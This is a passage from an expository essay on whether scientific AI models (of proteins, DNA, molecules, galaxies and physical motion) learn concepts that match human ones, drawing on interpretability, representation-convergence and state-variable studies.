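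Missing labels can also make an accurate feature fail. Suppose a feature responds to every real instance of a site and to nothing else, but the database lists only a share p of them. Its recall on the listed instances is 1 and its precision is p, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p), which exceeds 0.5 only if p is more than a third. A perfect feature for a site that curators had labelled in 30% of cases would count as unmatched. The gaps can be large, because identifying motifs by experiment is slow. *MotifAE* notes that the main database of short motifs in plants, animals and other complex organisms contained only about 350 as of 2025.

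An unmatched feature might also represent something biologists haven't recognised. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such features to generate hypotheses. Simon and Zou had Anthropic's Claude describe 1,200 features from examples of proteins that activated them, then use the descriptions to predict how strongly other proteins would activate them. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72. The accuracy of the predictions depended very little on how well a feature matched Swiss-Prot, so many unmatched features do seem to follow a pattern.

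But Claude had learned biology from human writing, and it also received the proteins' Swiss-Prot entries. The test favours patterns that people already have words for, so it's better at finding missing labels in the database than concepts nobody has. High scores for automatic descriptions also need to be compared with a baseline. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that features from randomised language models often scored about as well as features from trained ones.

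Some unmatched features may be artefacts of the autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports on autoencoders trained on the same layer of a language model, with only the random starting weights changed. In one case, only 30% of about 131,000 features appeared in both autoencoders. Autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty, like those in *InterPLM*, were more stable than those that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. A feature that recurred across several autoencoders and several protein models would be a better candidate for new biology than one that appeared once.

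The share of matched features also depends heavily on the matching rule. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined Geneformer, a model of gene activity in individual cells. Of its 82,525 working features, 52.4% were statistically associated with at least one entry in five databases. This doesn't show that Geneformer's concepts are more human than ESM-2's, because a feature can be associated with an entry without identifying it accurately, and five databases offer more chances for a match than one does.

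### From DNA to genes and viruses

People had already divided ESM-2's training sequences into proteins, mostly by using software to locate genes in DNA and translate them. A model trained on raw DNA has to learn where genes are. Evo 2, developed by the nonprofit Arc Institute, was trained on genomes from all domains of life and can process up to a million DNA letters at once.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, trained a sparse autoencoder on the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 and describes it in *Interpreting Evo 2*. The autoencoder has 32,768 features, according to *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026). Some features respond to DNA that codes for proteins, and others to the boundaries between exons, which code for protein, and introns, which interrupt them. Other features correspond to RNA molecules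 that help build proteins, and to alpha helices and beta sheets, the common local shapes of a folded protein. The features for helices and sheets are the most surprising, because Evo 2 was trained only on DNA, and these shapes form only after a cell has made the protein.

Goodfire scored features against known concepts with the same F1 method as Simon and Zou, but its announcement gives examples rather than the number that matched. The examples show that some of Evo 2's features match biological categories, but not what share. Goodfire also tried several layers and concentrated on layer 26 because it had "the most interesting biologically-relevant features" on first inspection. The online viewer described in Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* ranks features by how accurately they identify known concepts. This ranking suits biologists looking for useful features,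 but it means the best-known features were selected for resembling human categories.

One of these features, number 19,746, seemed to detect prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome. Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), who were not part of the project, later tested it in *LAMBDA* on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it was active almost only in the prophages, but in others it was noisy or responded to other regions. After smoothing and filtering, the feature had a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.636, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is chance. A classifier trained with labels on Evo 2's representations scored 0.680, and geNomad, an existing detection tool, scored about 0.79. A single feature that the autoencoder found without labels did almost as well as the classifier, so Evo 2 had learned something close to the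 biologists' category, though not a reliable version of it.

Lindsey and colleagues also compared trained and untrained versions of other genome models. They trained linear probes to tell fragments of viral DNA from fragments of bacterial DNA.

| Model | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| megaDNA | 0.260 | 0.910 |
| GENERanno | 0.418 | 0.979 |
| Nucleotide Transformer v2 | 0.583 | 0.951 |

The untrained networks scored well above zero, so a successful probe alone doesn't show that training produced a category. The difference between the trained and untrained scores is better evidence. Earlier studies had found that training gave genome models little advantage over random weights, but Lindsey and colleagues argue that those studies' tests were too easy.

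Classifiers built on the genome models scanned whole genomes and flagged 305 regions that the reference data didn't list as prophages. The researchers reviewed each region by hand and judged 22 to be likely viruses, 92 possible viruses, 113 weak candidates, and 78 either other kinds of mobile DNA or unlikely to be viral. They conclude that most of the apparent errors were real mobile elements that resemble prophages. The models may therefore have found a category slightly broader than the human one. If so, the boundary of "prophage" depends partly on biologists' interest in viruses, even though the DNA supports a wider group.

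People also influence these models by choosing which organisms to sequence and which sequences to train on. Goodfire trained its autoencoder on an even mix of bacterial-type genomes and genomes of more complex organisms, using only high-quality reference genomes. In the prophage tests, the weakest models were those trained entirely or mostly on human DNA. ProkBERT-mini, trained on carefully selected microbial genomes, scored 0.658 with only 110 million parameters, close to the much larger Evo 2. Lindsey and colleagues also note that collections of viral genes overrepresent viruses that infect common human pathogens. Medical interest can therefore affect which categories a model can learn and which ones researchers can recognise in it, but it can't explain why sequences in the same category resemble one another.

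### Fifty-nine models of matter

Matching a model against a database compares it with what biologists know. Researchers can also compare scientific models directly with one another. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take as input text strings that describe molecules, others the three-dimensional coordinates of atoms, and others protein sequences or structures. The comparison also included three general language models.

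The main measure was CKNNA (centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment), which considers only neighbours that two models share and accounts for how similar each pair is. On small molecules, string-based and coordinate-based models agreed more closely than the best-matched language and vision models in Huh and colleagues' work. Edamadaka and colleagues explain that a string specifies which atoms are bonded to which, and that these molecules were near their most stable shapes, so the bonds largely determine the coordinates. The two inputs therefore contain much the same information, unlike a photograph and its caption. Both also reveal which elements a molecule contains, so some agreement could come from composition alone. Protein sequence models and protein structure models agreed almost twice as closely as the best string-coordinate pairs.

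Edamadaka and colleagues also found that models with lower error in predicting the energies of 1,000 inorganic materials tended to have representations closer to those of UMA Medium, the best performer. Shared data could explain part of this trend, because UMA Medium had trained on the collection that supplied the test materials, and other models trained on that collection would also tend to predict those energies well. But the trend also appeared within model families, including some whose members differed mainly in size.

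Among the small-molecule models, MACE-OFF was a clear exception. It predicted energies well, but its representations were unlike those of the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules. As evidence, they note that one of the good models whose representations were alike did much better on a more varied chemical test. MACE-OFF also shows that a model can predict well without the common representation, at least within a limited domain.

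### Familiar and unfamiliar structures

Most of the coordinate-based models had trained on inorganic materials such as crystals. Edamadaka and colleagues compared their representations of familiar materials with their representations of OMol25, a collection that includes much larger and more complex molecules. They used a measure called information imbalance. For each item, find its nearest neighbour in model A, and then find that neighbour's rank, r, among the item's neighbours in model B. With N items,

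Δ(A → B) ≈ 2 × (average r) / N

If N is 1,000 and the average rank is 10, the imbalance is 0.02, so neighbours in A predict neighbours in B well. If they don't predict them at all, the average rank is about 500 and the imbalance is about 1. Two models contain much the same information only if the imbalance is low in both directions.

On familiar materials, strong models agreed closely, but weak ones differed from the strong ones and from one another. Training data affected agreement more than architecture did. For example, models with different architectures (eSEN and EqV2) trained on the same dataset agreed more than two eSEN models trained on different datasets.

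Nearly all the models performed badly on the unfamiliar molecules. Their representations now grouped by architecture instead of training data, and collapsed to similar ones that contained little information. High agreement can mean that models have missed the same things, as the Go programs did with rings. For example, two models that recorded only the number of atoms in each molecule would agree perfectly about which molecules were alike, but neither could distinguish molecules of the same size. The collapse was mainly in the broad arrangement of the molecules, while agreement about close neighbours was lower than for familiar materials.

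This makes it hard to accept the conclusion that the models are learning "a common underlying representation of physical reality". A representation of reality should still distinguish molecules when they are larger. Edamadaka and colleagues acknowledge that current models are limited by their training data and haven't learned truly universal structure. The results better fit the weaker claim that good models trained on similar physical problems find similar solutions within the range of their data.

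Other researchers dispute some of the reported agreement between models. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that Edamadaka and colleagues found strong alignment between some models of the Orb-v3 family and MACE, while Li and Walsh (2026) found that Orb-v3 models and MACE shared almost no neighbours. The review also calls for corrections for chance, like those that Gröger and colleagues applied to image and language models. The neighbour-based results may be fairly reliable, since *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that CKNNA was among the measures whose rising trend survived that correction. The trend for small molecules is less reliable, because it relies on a measure of overall geometry, the kind that the correction affected most.

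*From Plato to Aristotle* also notes that a protein sequence model and a structure model could agree just by grouping related proteins together, without learning any general connection between sequence and folding. This is possible because proteins with a common ancestor usually have similar sequences and similar structures. The review proposes comparing each model with a reference based only on how much of their sequence two proteins share. Agreement due to ancestry would still come from the world, since the family resemblance is real, but it would reflect the proteins' shared history and not necessarily physics.

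### Human choices in chemical data

None of these comparisons included people's judgements. Edamadaka and colleagues didn't ask chemists which molecules are alike or look for features that match chemical categories. Their study can support the claim that models agree with one another, but not that they share human concepts. *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (2026) draws a similar distinction for galaxy data, between agreeing in geometry and sharing usable physical information.

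People also influenced the models in ways that could produce some of the agreement. Most string-based models read SMILES, a notation that chemists designed. In SMILES, ethanol is CCO and benzene is c1ccccc1. The lower-case letters mark the ring as aromatic, which is a category chemists use, so a model that groups aromatic molecules may have picked up the category from the notation. Atomic coordinates don't label bonds or aromatic rings, so finding the same groups in a model that uses coordinates would be better evidence that the groups come from the molecules themselves.

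The general language models' representations of molecules depended heavily on the notation. They agreed strongly with those of the specialised string-based models when the language models received SMILES strings, but were close to noise when they received the same molecules as lists of atomic coordinates.

The training targets involve human choices too. Coordinate-based models usually learn to predict energies and forces from computer simulations, not from laboratory measurements. The simulations use density functional theory, an approximate way of calculating the behaviour of electrons, and researchers must choose which approximation to use. The models in the study had learned from calculations with different settings, so their energies weren't directly comparable. Edamadaka and colleagues corrected for this with

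ΔE = E − (w · c + b)

where E is the predicted energy, c lists how many atoms of each element are present, and w and b come from fitting a straight-line relationship to each model's predictions. What remains is the part of the energy that depends on how the atoms are arranged. The correction makes the predictions comparable, but it can't remove an error in the arrangement energies that all the simulations share. Models that learned to reproduce such an error would agree with one another and also score well, because the test energies came from simulations as well.

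Agreement with laboratory measurements would help rule out shared errors in the simulations. To test whether the models share human concepts, researchers could train a sparse autoencoder on a coordinate-based model and score its features against chemists' categories, with an untrained network as a baseline. *InterPLM* made this comparison for proteins. The chemistry version would use a model that had received neither chemists' notation nor their names for groups of atoms.

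## Telescope images and recorded motion

The chemical models learned from notation that chemists designed and energies they simulated. Telescopes and video cameras record physical events with less human interpretation, and physicists already describe those events well with quantities such as a galaxy's mass or a pendulum's speed. Researchers can therefore check whether a model trained on such recordings learns the same quantities. So far, models have often contained much of the information in these quantities but have seldom organized it as physicists do.

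### The same galaxies through different instruments

Huh and colleagues relied on human-written captions to compare vision models with language models. Astronomers can replace the caption with a second physical measurement of the same object. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) did this with galaxies that more than one instrument had observed. It paired images from Hyper Suprime-Cam (HSC), a camera on a large ground-based telescope, with three other sets of measurements.

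| Paired with HSC images | Type of measurement | Galaxies in both |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy Survey | Visible-light images from the ground | about 102,000 |
| James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) | Infrared images from space | about 1,670 |
| DESI | Spectra, which record a galaxy's brightness at each wavelength | about 18,600 |

Borrell and colleagues tested 31 image models from ten families and gave them no further training on astronomy. They gave each model the HSC picture of every galaxy and, separately, the picture from the other survey, then counted how many of a galaxy's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both sets of representations. A high count means the model arranges the galaxies similarly whichever telescope took the pictures. For the spectra, they compared each image model with Specformer, a model trained only on spectra.

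After correction for chance, the scores were 7–16% for JWST, 0.6–3.8% for the Legacy Survey and 0.5–1.4% for the spectra. The Legacy Survey's low scores are surprising, because its pictures resemble HSC's more than JWST's do, but the size of the pool probably explains them. Ten neighbours are 0.6% of 1,670 galaxies but only 0.01% of 102,000, so the Legacy Survey comparison requires much finer agreement. Koepke and colleagues found the same effect with captioned images.

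The comparison with spectra is the most interesting, because a spectrum is a curve, not a picture. With ten neighbours chosen from 18,600 galaxies, the overlap expected by chance is about 0.05%, and even the lowest score is roughly ten times that. Borrell and colleagues argue that the agreement must come from the physics of the galaxies, because images and spectra share almost no low-level statistics. This is slightly too strong, because a galaxy's colour in a picture is roughly its spectrum averaged over three broad bands, so some of the agreement could come from colour alone.

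Borrell and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict three quantities for each of 45,000 galaxies. Redshift is how far the expansion of the universe has stretched a galaxy's light, and it indicates distance. Stellar mass is the total mass of the galaxy's stars. The specific star-formation rate is how fast the galaxy forms new stars relative to that mass. Models with more accurate probes tended to have higher neighbour scores in all three pairings, even after the researchers accounted for model size and family.

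To test whether the physical information contributes to the agreement, the researchers removed the directions that the probes used from the representations of 21 pairs of models, all given HSC pictures. Agreement about neighbours fell in every pair, by an average of 7%. Removing the same number of random directions raised it by 7%. The three quantities therefore contribute to the agreement, but most of it remained after the probes' directions were removed.

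Agreement between models rose with size in 62% of the comparisons, but it mostly fell with size in the DINOv3 family. The smaller DINOv3 models learned by imitating the largest one. On JWST pictures, a much larger one of these shared more of its neighbours with this teacher than the smallest did (41% against 28%), but agreed less with other families on average (16% against 23%). Imitation can therefore make models more alike without bringing them closer to what independently trained models share.

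### Models trained on ordinary photographs

Only three of the 31 image models, all sizes of AstroPT, had trained on galaxy images. They learned from Legacy Survey images by predicting each part of a picture from the parts before it. The other 28 had trained on ordinary photographs, video or captioned web images, so they can't show what a model would learn without human data, but they do show that features learned from everyday pictures are also useful for galaxies. Some of the web collections may include galaxy pictures, but ImageNet, which several of the models trained on, has no galaxy category.

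AstroPT is better evidence. The table compares the largest AstroPT model with the largest V-JEPA 2 model, which learned from photographs and video. The scores are R² values, as in the chess study, so a perfect probe scores 1 and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

| Quantity and pictures | AstroPT, trained on galaxies | V-JEPA 2, trained on photographs and video |
|---|---|---|
| Redshift, HSC | 0.45 | 0.45 |
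| Stellar mass, HSC | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Star formation, HSC | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Redshift, JWST | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Stellar mass, JWST | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Star formation, JWST | 0.36 | 0.46 |

A model can therefore represent these quantities without having seen any everyday photographs. AstroPT also had the highest agreement with Specformer of any model, at 1.41%. This pair probably had the least human influence of any pair compared so far that received different kinds of input, because one model learned from telescope images and the other from spectra.

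The result would mean more with an untrained network as a baseline. Distant galaxies look fainter and redder, so brightness and colour alone may explain much of a probe's success. The "true" masses are also estimates. Astronomers calculate them by fitting theoretical templates to a galaxy's brightness at many wavelengths, so a successful probe matches that calculation, including any errors.

People also influenced the format of the data. Astronomers had already picked out the galaxies. Borrell and colleagues then converted three wavelength bands into the red, green and blue of an ordinary picture, and adjusted the brightness so that faint outer regions would show. These choices affect what a model can easily detect, though they don't supply the concept of mass.

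### Shared neighbours and failed predictors

Several of the same researchers later ran a stricter test. *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* examined every layer of 36 models, 33 trained on ordinary pictures and only three, all versions of AstroPT, trained on galaxies. It made 139 comparisons between surveys. Like Gröger and colleagues, the researchers used shuffling to account for chance and for the search over layers. All 139 comparisons still showed more agreement about neighbours than chance would produce.

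The researchers then tested whether a redshift predictor fitted on one survey would work on the other. They used 31 of the models and 45,000 galaxies with both HSC and JWST pictures. For each model, they fitted a linear predictor to its representations of one survey's pictures and applied it, unchanged, to its representations of the other survey's pictures.

The predictions were scored with R², which is 1 minus the predictor's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average. R² falls below 0 when the predictions are worse than that guess. Within a single survey, the mean R² was 0.503, so the squared error was about half that of guessing the average. Between surveys, R² was negative for every model in both directions, with a median of −1.43, which means the squared error was 2.43 times that of guessing the average.

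This can happen even if the neighbours match perfectly. Suppose a model represents each of four galaxies by two numbers, its redshift and its apparent size (in arbitrary units). The model puts redshift first for HSC pictures and size first for JWST pictures.

| Galaxy | True redshift | HSC representation | JWST representation | Prediction from JWST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 2 |
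| B | 2 | (2, 4) | (4, 2) | 4 |
| C | 3 | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 1 |
| D | 4 | (4, 3) | (3, 4) | 3 |

Swapping the two numbers leaves the distance between any two galaxies unchanged, so each galaxy keeps the same neighbours. The predictor fitted to HSC outputs the first number, which gives an R² of 1 on HSC. On JWST the first number is the size, so the predictor's squared errors add up to 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10. Guessing the average redshift of 2.5 gives 5, so R² is 1 − 10/5 = −1. The JWST representations still contain the redshift, and a new predictor fitted to them would recover it.

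In the actual test, both sets of representations came from the same network, so the difference must come from the pictures. A likely reason is that the same colour represents different wavelengths in the two surveys. The JWST pictures use only infrared light for their red, green and blue channels, while the HSC pictures use mostly visible light. A galaxy that looks orange in a JWST picture may therefore have a different redshift from one that looks orange in an HSC picture. A network trained on photographs represents how a picture looks, and its training would not teach it to correct for the filters.

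However, a negative R² doesn't prove that the predictor used the wrong property. If every prediction were too high by the same amount, about 1.56 standard deviations of the true redshifts, R² would also be −1.43, even though the predictor ranked all the galaxies correctly. Reporting the correlation between predicted and true redshifts would distinguish this case from the one in the table. The paper acknowledges that its conclusion covers only linear predictors reused without changes, and that an adapter between the surveys might work.

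In another test, which bears more directly on what the models share, the researchers removed everything in the representations that a linear function of brightness, colour and redshift could account for. About 97% of the agreement about neighbours remained, so most of it must depend on something else, perhaps a galaxy's shape, its tilt on the sky or the objects beside it. Borrell and colleagues likewise found only a modest effect when they removed the physical directions. High agreement is therefore a poor guide to physical content. In all eight comparisons, the layer that best matched galaxies across surveys predicted physical quantities less accurately than a layer chosen for that purpose.

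The angles between the probes' directions give some further support for a shared arrangement. Borrell and colleagues found that the angles between the directions for redshift, stellar mass and star formation were similar in every model. This is compatible with the failed transfers, because rotating a representation changes where the directions point but not the angles between them. But the quantities are correlated, so successful probes would tend to have related directions in any model. Part of the correlation comes from the telescopes, which at great distances detect only the brighter and therefore more massive galaxies.

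### Counting a pendulum's variables

Probes can find only quantities that researchers have already named. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) instead had a network find its own variables in videos of moving objects. They were looking for state variables, the smallest set of numbers that fully describes a system's condition and so determines what it does next. A swinging pendulum has two, usually its angle and its angular velocity (how fast the angle is changing). A double pendulum, in which a second arm hangs from the first, has four.

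A video frame of 128 × 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, but a single frame doesn't show which way a pendulum is moving. So the network received two consecutive frames and learned to predict the next two. Between input and output, it had to compress the frames into a shorter list of numbers, which was still much longer than the list of state variables.

Chen and colleagues estimated the number of variables from the geometry of these lists. If N(r) is the number of recorded states within a small distance r of a given state, then

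N(r) ∝ r^d

where d is the number of independent ways in which the system varies. Doubling the distance doubles the number of points along a line and quadruples it on a surface. If doubling the distance multiplies the number by 16, then d is 4, because 2⁴ = 16. A second network then compressed each list to exactly d numbers from which it could reconstruct the original. These numbers were the system's state variables, as far as the network was concerned.

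For the double pendulum, the method gave 4.7, according to the researchers' university (Columbia Engineering, 2022). Because positions and velocities come in pairs, the researchers round each estimate in the preprint to the nearest even number, which here gives the correct answer of 4. But this rounding relies on knowledge of mechanics that the method was meant to do without, and it can also fail. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) re-ran the method and compared it with a newer one.

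| System | Known number of variables | Estimate by the method of Chen and colleagues | Estimate by the newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 3.52 | 4.02 |
| Elastic pendulum | 6 | 4.46 | 6.00 |

Rounding 4.46 to the nearest even number gives 4 instead of 6. The newer method did not need this rounding on these systems. The correct number of variables is unknown for a lava lamp, an inflatable "air dancer" and the flames of a fireplace. The original method found 8 for each of the first two and 24 for the flames.

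The variables themselves were harder to recognise. Columbia Engineering reports that two of the four variables for the double pendulum loosely corresponded to the angles of the arms. The researchers tried to match the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, but found no good match. Each time they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables but different ones.

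The program's four variables still held information about the velocities. Chen and colleagues trained a small network to calculate the familiar quantities from them. It recovered each arm's angle with an error of about 10 degrees and the angular velocities with errors of 88 and 127 degrees per second. Those errors aren't small, but they were well below those from two simpler ways of compressing the same information to four numbers. The network had five layers, so it could combine the variables in complicated ways. The linear probes used on AlphaZero could not, so their success is better evidence that a concept was already in a usable form.

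### Equivalent sets of variables

Many different sets of variables predict equally well, so the changing variables are not a fault in the program. For example, suppose an object is 12 metres along a line and moving at a constant 2 metres per second. The table gives three descriptions of the object, each with the rule for calculating its values one second later.

| Variables | Now | Rule for the next second | Next |
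|---|---|---|---|
| Position x and velocity v | 12, 2 | x + v and v | 14, 2 |
| Position p and position one second ago q | 12, 10 | 2p − q and p | 14, 12 |
| Sum a = x + v and difference b = x − v | 14, 10 | (3a − b)/2 and (a + b)/2 | 16, 12 |

Anyone who has one of the three descriptions can calculate the other two. A physicist would object to the sum, which adds metres to metres per second, but the numbers in a network trained on pixels have no units. The pair of positions is close to what the network of Chen and colleagues received, since its input was two consecutive frames, so the network would not need to calculate a velocity.

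The same is true of any system. If s is a complete set of state variables and F is the rule that gives their next values, let u = h(s) be a new set, where h is any function that can be reversed. The rule for the new set is

next u = h(F(h⁻¹(u)))

The new rule converts the new variables back to the old ones, applies the old rule and converts the result to the new variables. Its predictions are exactly as good as the old rule's, provided the conversion is reversible. Chen and colleagues give a pendulum's kinetic and potential energy as an alternative to its angle and velocity, but strictly speaking these lose some information, because they are the same whether the pendulum is on the left or the right.

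The natural abstraction hypothesis has the same gap. Its condition for a good summary, P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)), is about what information the summary contains. If f(X) meets the condition, so does any reversible rearrangement of f(X). The number of variables needed to describe a pendulum comes from the world, so different learners should agree on it, but the condition can't explain why people use angle and velocity. Saying that a model "shares" a physical concept with people could therefore mean that it has the same information or that it uses the same variables. There is much better evidence that models have the same information.

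### Orbits without a law of force

Information in an unfamiliar form may be of little use for new problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. They compare the problem to the history of astronomy. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict them very accurately, but he couldn't explain them. Isaac Newton later derived the same orbits from a law of force that also applied to other problems:

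F = G × M × m / r²

Here M and m are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

The researchers simulated many solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict where the planets would go, using only the positions of the planets and the sun. It predicted orbits accurately even in solar systems outside its training data. They then trained it further on a few examples of the force on a planet at points along its orbit. If the model's representation of orbits had been based on Newtonian forces, these examples should have been enough for it to predict the force well, but its predictions were poor. The researchers also used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the force law implied by the predictions. The law made no physical sense, and it changed with the sample of solar systems.

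More data of the same kind seems unlikely to fix this. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up on why forces failed to emerge, reports that the training set already contained as many as 20 billion tokens (the units in which a transformer receives its data).

The failure is odd in one respect, because accurate predictions of position already determine the acceleration. For positions recorded at a short interval Δt,

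acceleration ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt²

If a planet's positions along one axis are 10, 12 and 13 at times one unit apart, its acceleration is 13 − 2 × 12 + 10 = −1. Force is mass times acceleration, but a small planet follows almost the same path whatever its mass, so the path is little help in working out the size of the force. The path does determine the force's direction and how it weakens with distance, yet the formulas that Vafa and colleagues recovered didn't resemble Newton's law. The model's outputs contained most of the information needed to calculate the force, but the model didn't use it on the new task.

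Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test called an inductive bias probe. They give a trained model many small new tasks in which the right answer depends only on the true state of the system. A model that has learned the state should give the same answer to two inputs that lead to the same state, and usually different answers to inputs that lead to different states. In the board game Othello, for example, different sequences of moves can produce the same board. The models they trained on Othello games only had to predict legal moves, and they tended to treat different boards as alike when the same next moves were legal.

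The same reasoning applies to the planets. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet repeated its ellipse around the sun. A model can continue an ellipse without any idea of force, as Kepler did. The experiment therefore shows that accurate prediction in such a simple simulated world isn't enough to produce the concept of force, but it doesn't show that the concept is merely human.

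### Pressures towards the physicists' variables

If prediction alone doesn't favour the variables people use, something else must have led people to them. Some possible pressures come from the world, and others from people.

Smoothness may help explain why some of the variables that AI models find resemble the ones humans use. Physical quantities such as angles change gradually, whereas the variables that Chen and colleagues found sometimes jumped from one video frame to the next. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* reports variables that stay continuous over time and closely resemble the familiar ones. For the single pendulum, one variable rose steadily as the angle fell, so it was essentially the angle with its sign reversed. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) also added constraints that favour smooth changes, and its variables followed orderly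 paths. Without those constraints, the variables for the same systems were highly disorganised.

In these cases, networks came close to familiar variables from video alone, without text or labels. The researchers did choose the smoothness constraint, and the first of the two titles makes clear that they wanted variables people would understand. But smoothness is a reasonable requirement for any description of a pendulum, since pendulums move smoothly. Smoothness alone doesn't single out the human set, however, because in the example of the moving object, the sum and difference change just as smoothly as the position and velocity do.

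A preference for simple rules would narrow the choice further. When an object moves at a constant speed, the rule for its velocity is "no change". If a learner tracked the sum and difference of position and velocity instead, both rules would need both variables. The way objects move would therefore give a learner penalised for complicated rules a reason to separate position from velocity.

Acting on the world could have a similar effect. A person can hold a pendulum at a chosen angle and then either release it gently or push it, which changes its starting velocity but not its starting angle. Someone who does this often will find it convenient to think of angle and velocity separately, but a network trained only on recordings doesn't need to separate them.

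Variety is probably the most important pressure towards a concept like force. Someone who only wants to predict orbits can use an ellipse, which is simpler than a law of force. The law becomes more useful when it also has to cover falling objects, tides and the pull of one planet on another. Huh and colleagues similarly argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. To test whether variety is enough, researchers could train one model on orbits, springs, collisions and falling objects, without equations or text, and repeat the test with a few examples of forces. If the model then recovered the correct law, variety in the physical world would be enough to produce the concept. If it still failed, researchers could test whether people rely on something the model lacks, such as a bias towards simple laws, the ability to intervene, or instruction from other people.

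## How well shared concepts hold up when data and training change

The models trained on recorded motion often contained the right physical information, but in a form that failed on new tasks. Whether a shared concept survives a change of task, data or training depends partly on why models and people share it. It should survive many changes if the structure of the world leads both to it, but a concept that a model copied from human writing may last only as long as human writing keeps influencing the model.

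According to the convergent abstraction hypothesis, a position between these two, learners reach the same concepts when their data, pressures and designs are similar. On this view, the agreement is real but can end when any of those conditions changes. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Change | The world supplies the concept | Human data supply it | Similar learning conditions produce it |
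|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs | Agreement holds wherever the same structure is present | It holds for the kinds of thing people described or photographed | It holds while the inputs resemble the shared environment |
| More ability | Agreement improves, unless the model finds better concepts than people have | The model reproduces human usage more exactly, including its mistakes | The result depends on what the extra ability makes worth representing |
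| A search for inputs that exploit the concept | Few inputs divide the model from people | Many may, where human examples were sparse | They exist wherever the designs or pressures differ |
| Less human material | Little is lost | Concepts fade or stop developing | Concepts change if the new training brings different pressures |

The two explanations make overlapping predictions, so one failure rarely decides between them. Go systems that misjudge encircling groups fail on a concept that the rules define exactly, and the models of molecules lost most of their useful structure on unfamiliar molecules. The world explanation can fit both cases, because a learner needs enough of the right experience to learn the structure that exists in the world.

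Greater ability might also affect models' concepts differently at different levels. Chris Olah, a researcher who studies the insides of neural networks, has suggested that very simple models are easy to understand, stronger ones have confused concepts because they lack the capacity for better ones, and models near human level become clearer again. Beyond that level, their concepts may become alien. A strong version of the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that models would stay about as easy to understand beyond human level, because human concepts would already be close to the best available. AlphaZero's unfamiliar chess concepts suggest that better concepts than ours are possible, at least in the small world of chess.

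The third kind of change, a deliberate search, is the hardest test of a concept. Suppose a classifier and a person disagree about one image in a million, and the classifier gives those images higher "toaster" scores than it gives any real toaster. An ordinary test would probably miss these images, as it would miss KataGo's error with rings. A search through five million images has a 99% chance of including at least one, and if it does, it will return a misclassified image instead of a toaster because it keeps the image with the highest score.

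### When one learner's concept carries over to another

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives mathematical conditions that guarantee a relationship between two learners' concepts. The learners, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with a latent variable, a quantity that the learner infers but doesn't observe, such as the bias of a coin. Their latent variables may be completely different, but under the paper's conditions Alice can be sure that hers is a function of Bob's, so anyone who knows the value of Bob's could calculate hers.

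Alice's latent variable, Λ, has to meet two conditions. The first is mediation:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Once the value of Λ is known, neither observation gives any further information about the other. The second condition is redundancy:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Any moderately large portion of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely, and once the temperature is known, the exact state of one portion gives almost no further information about the state of a distant one.

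The guarantee requires Bob's variable to meet the mediation condition too, but not the redundancy condition. His variable must then contain everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. That includes Alice's variable, because it can be read from either observation, so Bob's variable determines hers. If both variables are natural latents, each determines the other.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker condition is enough. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since knowing X₁ trivially removes any further connection between X₁ and X₂. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob can also use X₂, so her variable must be a function of X₂ too. These two requirements make up the redundancy condition.

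Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for this:

H(Alice's variable | Bob's variable) ≤ ε(mediation) + 2 × ε(redundancy)

Here H is the remaining uncertainty, in bits. The first error measures how far Bob's variable falls short of mediation, and the second is the uncertainty about Alice's variable left after seeing only one observation. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias flipped in two batches of 1,000. The more common side in one batch is nearly always the more common side in the other, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The coin's bias therefore determines the more common side to within about 0.12 bits.

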